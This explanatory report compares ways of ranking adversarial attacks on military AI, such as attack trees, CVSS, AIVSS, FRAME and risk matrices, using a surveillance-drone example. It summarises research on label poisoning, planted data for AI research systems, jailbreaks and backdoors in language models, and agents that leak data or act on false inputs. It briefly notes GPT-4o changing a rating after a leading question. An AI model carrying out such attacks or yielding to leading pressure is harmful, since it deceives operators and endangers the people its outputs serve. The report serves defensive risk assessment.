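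Running experiments on the last three leaves is realistic. Researchers have used experiments to measure a different kind of poisoning, in which an attacker plants false data for AI research systems to retrieve. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) reports that the attack worked at least partly in 59 percent of 450 runs, with a margin of error of less than five percentage points. Success depended partly on whether the system retrieved the false data and passed them on to later stages, which a tree would show as separate steps.

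An experiment to estimate an attack's probability of success has to match the attacker's access to data and feedback. *FRAME* (2025), a risk-assessment framework, separates poisoning attacks by whether the attacker has the real training data or a substitute, and by whether feedback comes during training or only after deployment. A red team with the contractor's own images and unlimited retraining would estimate the probability of success for a very well-informed spy.

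The analyst also needs to estimate the damage and detection leaves for the same number of false labels. More false labels do more damage but are easier to notice. An analyst who combines the damage from flipping 5 percent of labels with the chance of going unnoticed when flipping half a percent has scored an attack that nobody can carry out.

### When one cause opens two doors

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in a real attack tree. Suppose an attacker has to alter both the training labels and the test labels, which are kept in separate stores, and has a 10 percent chance of getting into each store. If the two break-ins are independent, the chance of getting into both stores is 1 percent.

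Suppose one administrator's password opens both stores, and the attacker has a 5 percent chance of stealing it. Without that password, the chance of getting into each store is about 5.3 percent, so the overall chance for each store is still 10 percent. But the chance of getting into both is now 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.053 × 0.053), or about 5.3 percent. The independent calculation understated this risk by a factor of about five.

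Under an OR node, assuming independence overstates the probability instead. If access to either store were enough, the independence formula would give 19 percent, but the true figure would be 14.7 percent because the successes tend to occur together. Most trees contain both kinds of node, so an analyst can't assume that ignoring shared causes is cautious.

In the drone example, the obvious shared cause is the labeling subcontractor. If the same company also labels the test images, a bribed labeler can mark launchers as empty road in both the training and test sets, and the test before deployment will count the model's mistakes as correct. Allowing for this by raising the last leaf from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the root from 20 percent to 36 percent.

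Under an AND node, multiplication becomes valid again if the analyst scores each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded. For a cause that affects several branches, the analyst can calculate the tree once with the cause present and once without it, then average the two results, weighted by the probability of each case. Software can also handle trees in which the same leaf appears in several places. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that calculating measures such as the cheapest attack on these trees is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast on every large tree, but this shouldn't be a problem for a tree with six leaves. Noticing the shared cause is harder, since an analyst who draws two password leaves may never ask whether they involve the same password.

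### Choosing tests with the tree

The tree is useful even though nobody can fill in the bribery leaf. If that leaf's value could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.80 and the other leaves are unchanged, the root moves only from 15 to 29 percent, because the spy has other ways in. The leaf for the test before deployment matters much more. If its value could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, the root moves from 4 to 36 percent. An experiment could narrow that range in a few days, so a program with 40 red-team days should start there.

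Elasticity alone wouldn't lead to this choice, because it gives the last three leaves the same score of 1. Testing priority should depend on how much a leaf could change the root probability, given the leaf's uncertainty, and on whether a test can reduce that uncertainty. Bryant similarly recommends spending scarce test resources on leaves with high probabilities or wide uncertainty.

A value of 20 percent at the root is only the chance that an attack succeeds once somebody tries it. Schneier listed the likelihood that an attacker will try as a separate value for a leaf, so an analyst who also wants that likelihood has to estimate it separately.

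### Checking predictions against tests

One advantage of a numerical probability over a rating such as "moderate" is that test results can contradict the number. Bryant proposes that analysts finish the tree before testing begins and then compare its predictions with what the testers manage to do. He argues for such comparisons at greater length in a 2022 article, *Measuring the Measurers*.

There is little evidence so far that the predictions are accurate. In the 2025 article, Bryant leaves validation on real, complex systems to future research. In his 2024 briefing, he notes that a military review committee accredited the attack-simulation tool he used, in 2020 and again in 2023, but he doesn't compare predicted and observed success rates. Lardieri, Harrison and colleagues at Lockheed Martin have had similar trouble with cyber table tops. In *A Statistical Review of the Cyber Test Process*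 (2024), they propose scoring those exercises by how well their predictions match later test findings, but they couldn't confirm the necessary data with past teams.

A single prediction is hard to check. If an expert gives an attack a 7 percent chance of success, 42 independent attempts would all have to fail before a tester could conclude, at the usual 5 percent significance level, that the estimate was too high. Attempts by the same team on the same ground station aren't independent, because they all depend on whether the software has the same flaw. The 7 percent mostly reflects the expert's uncertainty about whether it does.

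Pooling predictions works better, as Bryant recognizes. If analysts give 50 unrelated steps a 20 percent chance each, about ten should succeed. Twenty successes would be strong evidence that the analysts are overconfident about the defenses. Ten successes would be encouraging, though some individual estimates could still be badly wrong in opposite directions.

Testers often start with more access than a real enemy would have, so analysts would need to score the attack tree's leaves twice, once for the testers and once for the enemy. Test results can directly correct the testers' scores, but analysts would have to judge how the two compare before applying the same correction to the enemy's scores.

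## Vulnerability severity scores for AI

Filling in an attack tree takes a lot of expert judgment. A program could instead use a ready-made system for rating the severity of vulnerabilities, with standard instructions and a scale from 0 to 10. It could score every attack on the drone and test the highest-scoring attacks first.

### What CVSS measures

The industry standard for scoring vulnerability severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), from FIRST, an international association of security incident response teams. Version 4.0 is newer, but *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) describes version 3.1 as still the most used. The version 3.1 formula is simple enough to work by hand.

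A rater chooses a value for each of eight factors. Four describe how hard the flaw is to exploit: where the attacker has to be (network, adjacent network, local or physical), how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether a user has to do something first. Three more rate the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high. The last, scope, records whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. Each value has a numerical weight, and if the damage doesn't spread, the formulas are:

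exploitability = 8.22 × location × complexity × privileges × user interaction

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

base score = exploitability + impact

C, I and A are the weights for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The rater caps the sum at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place.

Suppose the drone contractor's training software has a bug in its image-loading code that lets a malicious image run an attacker's commands when an engineer opens it. The weights are 0.55 for local access, 0.77 for low complexity, 0.85 for needing no privileges and 0.62 for needing the engineer to open the file, so exploitability is 1.83. The attacker gains full control of the computer, which means high damage (0.56) on all three counts and an impact of 5.87. The total rounds up to 7.8, in the "high" band (7.0 to 8.9).

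The CVSS base score rates severity rather than risk. It has no term for the chance that someone attempts the attack, and its exploitability rating measures ease, not probability. CVSS also adds exploitability and impact, whereas the risk equation multiplies likelihood by consequence. A flaw that is almost impossible to exploit therefore still scores about 6 if the damage would be total, although its risk would be close to zero. The damage ratings describe computers and data, so a bug that corrupts every payroll record and one that hides every missile launcher could both count as high integrity damage. Raters can add optional factors for the maturity of exploit code and for an organization's own security needs, but these don't measure the chance of an attempt or the loss to a mission.

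A severity score also doesn't determine which attacks to test first, because that depends on the resources a test would take and what it would reveal. If the file-loading bug is well known and the supplier has released a fix, the contractor should install it, and the red team may learn little from spending a day on the bug.

### Scoring a painted roof

A roof pattern that hides a truck from the drone is much harder to score. None of the four locations fits well, because the enemy neither uses a network nor touches the aircraft. A rater could defend "physical", since the attack uses paint, or "network", since the enemy acts from a distance. Complexity is high if the pattern took months to optimize, but low if mud would work equally well. The integrity score depends on whether one convoy goes undetected, which is low damage, or analysts can no longer trust the boxes, which is high.

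| Attack | Location | Complexity | Integrity damage | CVSS 3.1 | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof pattern | Physical | High | Low | 2.0 | Low |
| Roof pattern | Physical | High | High | 4.2 | Medium |
| Roof pattern | Network | High | High | 5.9 | Medium |
| Roof pattern | Network | Low | High | 7.5 | High |
| File-loading bug | Local | Low | High | 7.8 | High |

The same truck scores anywhere from 2.0 to 7.5. The top score is close to that of the file-loading bug, though the two weaknesses have little in common. The bug exists in particular versions of one program, can probably be exploited almost every time, and disappears when the contractor installs an update. The pattern works some fraction of the time, depending on altitude and light. Retraining may make it less effective, but no update removes the weakness outright.

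The bug's high CVSS ratings for confidentiality and availability reflect the greater power it gives an attacker. But CVSS has no factor for success rate, and the base score is the same whether or not a fix exists. Someone who saw only the scores of 7.5 and 7.8 could not tell that one problem needs a software update and the other needs test flights.

### Scores for attacks on language models

Mansour Bahar and Wazan tried four scoring methods on 56 published attacks on large language models. They chose eight attacks of each of seven types, including evasion, model extraction, poisoning and two kinds of jailbreak. Besides CVSS and a decision tree called SSVC, they used two older methods:

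- DREAD, originally from Microsoft, is the average of five ratings out of 10, for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability.
- The OWASP Risk Rating, from the Open Web Application Security Project, a nonprofit, multiplies likelihood by impact. Its likelihood averages eight ratings, including the attackers' motivation and number, so it contains a guess about the chance of an attempt.

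The researchers used three AI systems, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity, to score 56 attacks four ways because the task could take human experts months or years. They then averaged the answers and checked the reasoning.

Most factors barely varied. The location was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks. Damage on the DREAD scale was mostly 7, 8 or 9, and discoverability was usually 5 or 6. All eight extraction attacks had the same CVSS values except for complexity, so complexity alone determined whether an attack scored 6.8 (the five "complex" attacks) or 8.6 (the three "simple" ones).

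Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that the existing methods are inadequate for these attacks, largely because the factors describe technical damage to software and networks, while many attacks on language models change what the model writes. They are probably right about the factors, but the low variation in scores is weak evidence that the factors are inadequate. Low variation is a fault only if the attacks differ in how dangerous they are, and the study has no independent measure of danger. Much of the analysis also compares attacks of the same type, which should get similar scores, and averaging three raters' scores narrows the spread further. Some final scores did vary, with CVSS scores for the eight poisoning and backdoor attacks ranging from 5.3 to 9.3.

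Their suggestion to include success rates is more useful. They note that a jailbreak may fail on one attempt and still succeed over many. In the drone example, repetition can hurt the attacker instead. If a roof pattern fools the model half the time and the drone makes four independent passes, the truck stays hidden on all four only one time in 16. A rater therefore needs to know both the success rate for a single image and how many chances each side gets.

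### How far raters agree

A score is only useful for comparing attacks if different raters would choose roughly the same values. Mansour Bahar and Wazan warn that organizations may interpret the CVSS criteria differently. They tested the AI raters on nine known software flaws that already had human-validated scores, and the AI raters matched every CVSS value for seven of them. For one of the others, the attacker needed high privileges in the existing score but none according to the AI raters, and that one difference raises the score from 7.2 to 9.8.

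Agreement on SSVC was worse. The AI raters matched 27 of 36 values, but they got the complete set right for only one flaw in nine. The researchers mostly attribute the differences to changes since the original assessments. That is plausible for two flaws that attackers may have stopped exploiting, but less so for three where the disagreement concerned how much control the flaw gives an attacker. The better CVSS result may overstate the AI raters' ability, since scores for known flaws are public and the models could have seen them in training.

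The 56 new attacks had no published scores to copy, and the AI raters sometimes disagreed about basic points. GPT-4o at first rated jailbreaks that use a model's internal workings as harming only confidentiality. The other two raters included integrity, and GPT-4o changed its answer after the researchers asked a leading question, so some of the final agreement came from the researchers. Human raters in a meeting can influence each other in the same way, so a drone program should record each person's scores before anyone discusses them. If one engineer gives the roof pattern a 2.0 and another gives it a 7.5, the average hides their disagreement, which is the most useful result of the exercise.

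### AIVSS: adding points for autonomy

OWASP developed the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for agents, AI systems that plan and take actions through software tools. It released version 0.8 on March 19, 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). The system is based on the idea that an agent's abilities make an ordinary flaw worse. For example, a database flaw in a passive reporting tool is dangerous, but an agent with the same flaw could read the data, interpret them and email them to a competitor.

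The rater starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and then scores ten factors as 0, 0.5 or 1:

- acting without human approval
- access to powerful tools
- control through natural language
- use of sensors or other context
- unpredictable behavior
- opacity
- memory that lasts between sessions
- changing identity or permissions
- working with other agents
- modifying itself

The formulas are:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

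AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if nobody has reported an exploit. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak defenses, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an agent that runs a water-treatment plant, and the agent shuts off a city's water. The CVSS score is 6.9 and the factors add up to 7.5. The uplift is 3.1 × 0.75 × 0.97, or 2.26, which brings the final score to 9.2, in the "critical" band. OWASP gives one full point of the 7.5 for working with other agents, because this agent coordinates with physical infrastructure. A rater who didn't count physical infrastructure as an agent could give that factor zero, which would lower the final score to 8.9, in the "high" band.

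The formula also pushes scores together near the top. Across OWASP's ten examples, CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four bands, while AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven critical and three high. OWASP tells users to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so a team with these ten findings would have only two groups to choose between. Only one pair of examples changes places between the CVSS and AIVSS rankings, and both are critical, although OWASP says AIVSS can "significantly reshuffle" the CVSS order.

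AIVSS would add little for the drone, whose vision model only draws boxes while people make the decisions. Giving the drone half a point for using sensor data and a full point for opacity would raise a flaw with a CVSS score of 5 to 5.7. If the ten factors, threat multiplier and mitigation factor are the same for every attack on the drone, AIVSS ranks the attacks in the same order as CVSS.

The threat multiplier is a bigger concern for military users. OWASP recommends 0.97 by default, but a rater who finds no reported exploit could choose 0.50 and nearly halve the uplift. An enemy has good reason to keep a working attack on a surveillance drone secret, so the absence of reports is weak evidence that none exists.

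### FRAME: adding measured success rates

*FRAME* uses results from published experiments, which makes it a better fit for a painted truck. The system's owners first choose one type of attacker and fill in a questionnaire. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Multiply the scores, each from 0 to 1, for all the conditions the attack needs, such as access to training data. Take the logarithm and rescale the results so that the most feasible attack gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0.
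2. Estimate the success rate from published attacks on similar systems, with more weight on closer matches.
3. Multiply feasibility by success rate, separately for digital and physical versions of the attack, and combine them as 1 − (1 − digital) × (1 − physical).
4. Multiply the result by the impact and by 10.

Impact combines the severity of each kind of harm and, according to the accompanying text, rises with severity. The natural formula is therefore 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …, where each s is a severity from 0 to 1. The printed equation omits the first "1 −", which would make worse attacks score lower. If the roof pattern has a feasibility of 0.9, a physical success rate of 0.5, no digital version and an impact of 0.4, its score is 10 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.8.

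The "likelihood" from step 3 of the framework is closer to a success probability, because the formula doesn't estimate whether the chosen attacker will try. It isn't quite a probability either, because the rescaling gives the most feasible attack a 1 even if every attack on the system is very hard.

The success rates come from papers published since 2010 in prominent journals and conferences. GPT-4o extracted the figures, and a manual check of 50 records found an average accuracy of 0.8. More than half of the papers are about computer vision, which makes the data more useful for the drone. The records also separate physical attacks from digital ones, and the digital attacks succeed more often. Researchers are more likely to publish attacks that work, so the rates are probably too high for an enemy using paint on a moving truck.

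The evaluation covered six real systems, including an email malware filter and a satellite communication system. People who worked on each system filled in the questionnaire and said whether they agreed that the top-ranked attacks were the biggest risks. Three experts in adversarial machine learning then discussed the results and rated them as a group. They gave the rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy. For individual attacks in the top five, the averages were 9.2 for the accuracy of the score and 8.9 for relevance.

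These ratings are encouraging but weak evidence, because everyone saw the ranking before judging it, and it is easy to agree with a plausible list. A better test would have the experts rank the attacks before seeing the output. Better still, a red team could attack the six systems and compare its results with the scores.

*FRAME* also appears to make a mistake in its example of updating scores after adding a defense. In a system that ranks product reviews, the top risk, with a score of 5.984, was an attacker who keeps rewriting a fake review until it ranks well. Retraining the model to resist such attacks cut their success rate to 30 percent, so *FRAME* multiplied the score by 0.3 and got 1.795, which is below the 2.849 for an attack that slows the system down. But the original score already included the original success rate, so the multiplier should be the new rate divided by the old one.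 If the attack had worked 60 percent of the time before retraining, its score should fall only to 2.992, and it would still be the top risk.

*FRAME* covers only adversarial machine-learning attacks, so it excludes the file-loading bug, which is an ordinary software flaw. A program could score the bug with CVSS and the roof pattern with *FRAME*, but comparing the resulting 7.8 and 1.8 would be meaningless because the two scales measure different things, even though both end at 10.

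### Who set the weights?

Most of the numbers in these formulas are judgments, although the two decimal places make them look like measurements. CVSS weights are for flaws in ordinary software and networks. DREAD and AIVSS count every factor equally, which is also a judgment. AIVSS, for example, gives an agent's ability to act without human approval the same weight as its use of natural language, and few people responsible for a weapon would agree with that.

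OWASP is open about some of this. It describes the 0.67 for strong defenses as a provisional value from "design consensus" that users' data should eventually correct. It also warns that its scores only put findings in order, so the distance between 5 and 6 needn't equal the distance between 9 and 10. (The formula adds and multiplies them anyway, a problem that risk matrices share.)

In December 2025, OWASP asked its contributors which of ten agent risks were most severe. It calls the result an "external validation signal", but the contributors are not really external to the framework, and their answers don't clearly support its scores. They ranked manipulation of an agent's goals near the top, but the worked example of that risk has the lowest score of the ten, 7.1. They ranked cascading failures near the bottom, but the example of that risk scores 9.4. Each example is only one scenario,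 so these mismatches don't prove the formula wrong, but the survey doesn't validate it either.

*FRAME* has the best evidence for one of its inputs, the success rate, but it also depends on choices that experiments can't settle. One is a tiny constant that keeps the formula from taking the logarithm of zero. Suppose the best attack has a feasibility of 0.5, another has 0.05 and a third is impossible. The middle attack's rescaled feasibility is 0.82 if the constant is one millionth and 0.63 if it is one thousandth. With either constant, an attack that was a tenth as feasible as the best one is rated more than half as feasible after rescaling.

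### Decision trees that output an action

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of a score. The rater answers a few questions, and the answers lead to an action. In the version for software suppliers, the questions cover whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how useful it is to an attacker, how much control it gives them, and whether it threatens public safety. The possible actions are to defer work on a fix, schedule it, do it ahead of the normal cycle, or do it immediately. Organizations that install fixes use a different tree because they make different decisions.

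A tree makes disagreements easier to find, because two raters who reach different actions can trace the branch where they diverged. But it can sort attacks as poorly as a score does. When Mansour Bahar and Wazan applied the supplier tree to 32 evasion, extraction, inference and poisoning attacks, 28 were rated "immediate". The question about exploitation hardly helped to separate attacks, since 53 of the full set of 56 had only a published demonstration. It would help even less with military AI, where "no known exploitation" may just mean that nobody has reported any.

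The standard actions also don't suit a red team. "Immediate" suits the file-loading bug, but no supplier's patch can stop people from painting the pattern on a truck roof. A drone program could draw its own decision tree, with actions such as scanning for a known flaw, spending red-team days or starting a test with access already granted. If the tree first asked whether a software update would remove the weakness, the file-loading bug would go to a scan and the roof pattern to a flight test, without anyone having to compare scores of 7.8 and 7.5.

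## The likelihood-consequence matrix and what it can rank

Severity scores mostly leave out the chance that anyone will attempt an attack. A risk matrix, a grid that converts likelihood and consequence ratings into a level of risk, is supposed to include it. In his 2024 briefing, Bryant describes a matrix as the most common way to measure how well US weapon systems would survive a cyber attack, when this is measured at all.

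### NIST's five-by-five matrix

A standard US version comes from NIST's *Special Publication 800-30*, a guide to risk assessment from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Analysts rate the chance that an adversary starts an attack, then the chance that the attack does harm once started. One lookup table combines these into an overall likelihood, and another combines that with the impact. Every scale has the same levels: very low (0–4), low (5–20), moderate (21–79), high (80–95) and very high (96–100). Here is the final table, with impact down the side:

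| Impact | Very low likelihood | Low likelihood | Moderate likelihood | High likelihood | Very high likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Low | Moderate | High | Very high | Very high |
| High | Low | Low | Moderate | High | High |
| Moderate | Very low | Low | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Low | Very low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low |

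Likelihood here is a score based on evidence, experience and judgment, according to a footnote, although the numbers look like percentages. The first lookup table also doesn't combine scores by multiplying them. If an enemy has a 30 percent chance of trying an attack and a 30 percent chance of succeeding, the chance of both is 9 percent, which is "low" on NIST's scale, but the table gives "moderate".

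Suppose the enemy is moderately likely to try each of the two attacks on the surveillance drone from the opening example. The roof pattern works half the time and reduces the mission's value by a tenth, so it has moderate likelihood and low impact. The poisoned labels work one time in five, so they have low likelihood, and their impact is moderate or high depending on whether finding launchers counts as a primary function. The matrix rates both attacks as low risk.

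In the original calculation, the order of these attacks depended on whether the enemy was more than 2.4 times as likely to try the roof pattern. In NIST's matrix, a low-impact attack can't be rated above low risk, so the roof pattern stays at low risk even if the enemy is certain to try it.

### How defense organizations adapt the matrix

*Widget Deliveries Cybersecurity Risk Assessment Methodology* (Wiehe and Farnsworth, 2020), a briefing that the US Missile Defense Agency cleared for release, adapts NIST's tables and uses an invented drone delivery company as its example. It chains five matrices. The first uses ease of access and ease of exploitation to rate the likelihood that someone carries out the attack. The second uses defenses and resilience to rate the likelihood that the attack works. The third combines the two likelihoods, the fourth rates the consequence, and the fifth gives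 the risk.

This method largely replaces the enemy's intent with the ease of the attack. Covering a truck with mud would score near the top because it requires no network access or technical knowledge. This is convenient when intelligence is missing, but it assumes that enemies favor whatever is easiest. The risk rating also depends on the template. An attack with very high likelihood and moderate consequence is high risk in Wiehe and Farnsworth's final matrix but moderate risk in NIST's. Wiehe and Farnsworth acknowledge that all such methods are subjective and can support only relative rankings.

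The number of levels also varies. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes three to eight bands on each axis as typical. DoD's *Defense AI Guide on Risk*, which is voluntary, uses four. A likely event with extreme consequences scores 12, and a safeguard that makes it very unlikely cuts the score to 4. The guide then adds up the scores in each risk category, so twelve trivial risks scoring 1 each would equal one likely event with extreme consequences. The international standard on risk assessment rules out such addition, according to *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015).

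### A missile-defense network

The partly declassified US analysis *Integrating Network Risk Analysis Methodologies into Command and Control, Battle Management Communications* shows how analysts have used likelihood and consequence to choose tests for C2BMC, the network that connects missile-defense sensors to weapons. They wanted to identify the most likely and most damaging attacks before an exercise so that testers could portray them realistically.

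They began with four missions, including planning and communications, and judged how badly each would suffer if the network lost a service or if someone stole or altered its data. They then rated what each attack would do to those services and data. For likelihood, they combined the competence of possible attackers with the vulnerability of the network, using 82 questions about the network's protections and other questions about the attacks. They plotted the attacks on a chart for each mission, with both axes running from 0 to 100 percent.

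A continuous axis avoids sorting every attack into one of five bins, but these percentages are calculated from categorical answers. One question is how long an attacker would be on the network before striking. "Several weeks" scores 60 and "a week or less" scores 40. Combining such answers doesn't produce a probability, and the analysts claim only that the rating correlates with relative likelihood.

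The inputs were also weak. Cybersecurity analysts without direct missile-defense expertise took them from documents and a few interviews, and recommended that experts review them before anyone used the results. The analysis didn't account for another C2BMC installation taking over from a damaged one. The released copy omits nearly all the ratings, so outsiders can't compare the ranking with what testers later found.

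### Do the bins keep attacks in order?

The case for ranking attacks with a matrix assumes that experts can put each attack in the right bins, that the bins keep the attacks in order, and that multiplying the bin numbers ranks the attacks by risk. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Cox, the best-known critic of these matrices, found problems with all three assumptions.

Experts who agree about an attack may still put it in different bins. Suppose a roof pattern usually hides a fuel truck but occasionally hides a missile launcher. One rater scores the average loss and another scores the worst case, and neither is wrong. Cox argues that nobody can categorize severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain, and that two users can give the same risk opposite ratings. Clear definitions help, and NIST recommends writing down the reason for each rating, but raters still have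 to put a borderline attack in one bin or the other.

Along one axis, a matrix can rank values in different bins but not values in the same bin. NIST's moderate level, for example, includes both a 21 percent chance and a 79 percent chance. Cox calculates that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than a tenth.

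Multiplying the bin numbers can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In this example, likelihood is the chance that an attack is attempted and succeeds, and every bin is 0.2 wide.

| Attack | Likelihood | Share of mission lost | Bins | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.39 | 0.39 | 2 and 2 | 4 | 0.152 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.61 | 2 and 4 | 8 | 0.128 |

A team that follows the scores tests B first, although A's expected loss is 19 percent higher. The mistake happens because A is near the top of both its bins and B is near the bottom of both.

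This particular mistake is rare. If attacks were spread evenly within the two cells, about 1 in 300 pairs with one attack from each would be ranked in the wrong order. Rankings are much less reliable when the scores are closer. An attack in likelihood bin 1 and loss bin 5 scores 5, so it ranks above any attack in A's cell, but that order would be wrong half the time.

NIST's matrix, which doesn't multiply bin numbers, rates A and B as moderate on both scales, so it can't separate them. It can also rank attacks in the wrong order. If its scales are percentages, an attack with a likelihood of 20 and an impact of 95 is low risk, while one with 21 for both is moderate risk, even though the first has more than four times the expected loss.

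Matrices rank attacks worst when likely attacks do little damage and damaging attacks are unlikely. Vatanpour and colleagues explain Cox's example, a two-by-two matrix in which likelihood and severity always add up to the same total. If that total is 0.75 and each axis splits at 0.5, an attack with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 is rated medium, with an expected loss of 0.065. An attack with a likelihood of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35 is rated low, but its expected loss is 0.14. Every "medium" attack on this line is less risky than every "low" one, so a random ranking would be more accurate. The drone's two attacks fit this pattern if paint is easy for the enemy and bribery is hard.

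Vatanpour and colleagues checked how much this matters in practice, using Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread. The more severe infections were much less common, as Cox's argument requires, but the matrix still put the low and medium risks in the right order. They found a reversal only after adding made-up data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. This is mildly reassuring, but the test was weak because it covered only 12 infections, none rated high risk.

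### Why better coloring doesn't solve the problem

Most matrices color the cells green, yellow and red. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that explains Cox's proofs, starts with the modest requirement that every attack in a red cell should be riskier than every attack in a green one.

Attacks with the same expected loss lie on a curve, because doubling the loss makes up for halving the likelihood. Red and green cells can't share an edge, because cell edges are straight and a curve crossing the shared edge would leave some green attacks with a higher expected loss than some red ones. The bottom row can't contain a red cell either, because its likelihoods go down to zero, and even an attack that would lose the whole mission has almost no expected loss if its likelihood is almost zero.

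Cox also requires that a small increase in likelihood and impact not move an attack straight from green to red, and that cells containing the same extreme levels of risk have the same color. Together, the three requirements make the entire bottom row and left column green, so every attack in the lowest likelihood band is green, including one that could destroy the mission.

Designers often break these rules. Most of the oil-industry papers in a review published by JPT, a petroleum magazine, had inconsistently colored matrices, and some red cells were less risky than yellow ones. Wiehe and Farnsworth also break the rules by assigning yellow to a very unlikely attack with very high consequences. Many commanders would probably agree with this, which suggests that they care about more than the average loss.

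### Expected mission loss

An analyst who has the original numbers can avoid the binning errors by multiplying the probability by the loss, which gives what Bryant calls expected mission loss. For example, a 10 percent chance of losing 50 percent of capability is an expected mission loss of 5 percent. If the probability is conditional on an attempt, the analyst must also multiply by the chance of an attempt.

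This puts attacks A and B in the right order and shows how close they are. It also lets a program compare fixes by the expected loss each one removes per dollar. Bryant shows how to get the figure from a simulation of armed drones. Without a cyber attack, the drones struck an average of 4.4 targets out of 5. With an attack that worked in some runs and failed in others, the average was 2.5, an expected mission loss of 38 percent. That figure already includes the chance that the attack fails, so multiplying it by the attack's probability of success would count that chance twice.

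Multiplying likelihood by consequence still requires estimates of both, and Bryant himself says that "the problem isn't the math—it's the inputs". If A's true likelihood is 0.32 instead of 0.39, B has the higher expected loss. Nobody can estimate the chance of an attack on a military AI system that precisely, so uncertainty about the inputs may matter more than the errors that binning adds.

Expected mission loss can also be the same for a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance. A 1 percent chance of losing the whole mission and a 50 percent chance of losing 2 percent of it both give an expected loss of 1 percent. A unit can plan around the nuisance but may never recover from the disaster. Analysts should therefore show commanders the probability and the loss as well as their product.

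### When a matrix is good enough

Most defenders of matrices don't claim that the rankings are precise. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, argues that a matrix keeps a workshop on track, presents complicated information concisely and prompts discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. Matrices also take few resources to use. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), though critical of them, acknowledges that they are popular when there is little or no data, as is the case with attacks on military AI.

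An article from Wolters Kluwer, however, argues that people who debate whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 should instead map out possible accidents and check the safeguards. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* says that a matrix can hide the difference when one risk is orders of magnitude larger than the others. Even Cox recommends using matrices cautiously rather than abandoning them.

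Matrices are easier to trust when users can check the results. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, propose a way for weather forecasters to base warnings on matrices and evaluate those warnings afterwards. Forecasters can learn from many past storms, but a drone program has no comparable record of attacks.

A matrix is most useful to a red team when one attack is in a higher bin than another on both axes. If the raters binned both correctly, the higher-binned attack has the higher expected loss whatever the exact values are. If attacks were spread evenly over a five-by-five grid, the matrix would rank about a third of all pairs this way. The drone program could use it to postpone testing attacks that are clearly minor, but not to choose between the roof pattern and the poisoned labels, because one is more likely to work and the other does more damage.

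When attacks have similar ratings, NIST suggests asking several further questions, including whether one attack would make others more likely. Stealing the drone's vision model makes evasion easier, so the theft should rank above an equally rated attack that doesn't make any other attack more likely.

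## Estimating likelihood when no incident record exists

Analysts can estimate some parts of an attack's likelihood even without a record of past attacks, so it helps to separate them.

### Attempt, access and effect

An attack's success probability depends on whether the attacker gets the necessary access and whether the attack then works. Writing these separately gives

likelihood = P(attempt) × P(access, given an attempt) × P(effect, given access)

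Suppose an enemy wants a surveillance drone to miss a truck. It could break into the drone's computer and alter the images before the model processes them. If, to use invented numbers, the break-in works 2 percent of the time and the altered images then fool the model 98 percent of the time, the attack succeeds about 2 percent of the time. Painting the truck's roof requires no break-in, so if the paint fools the model 10 percent of the time, that attack succeeds 10 percent of the time. An analyst who compared only the 98 percent with the 10 percent would wrongly conclude that the image attack is more likely to succeed.

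The National Academies call strong cyber defense the first line of defense against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks, so the access term can make a big difference to the likelihood estimate. Access can also affect the attempt term. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues point out in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND study, that an enemy inside a military network could also launch more destructive attacks. Such an enemy might not bother attacking the model.

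### The exploitation rate for ordinary software

Ordinary software has something close to a base rate. Publicly reported flaws get an identifier, called a CVE, and several organizations list the flaws that attackers are known to have used. The security company VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list in the first half of 2026, equal to about 1.4 percent of the number published in the same months, according to its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

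The share was still about 1.4 percent in November (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). By then the year's total had passed 100,000 flaws, more than twice as many as in all of 2025. VulnCheck believes researchers found most of them with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*).

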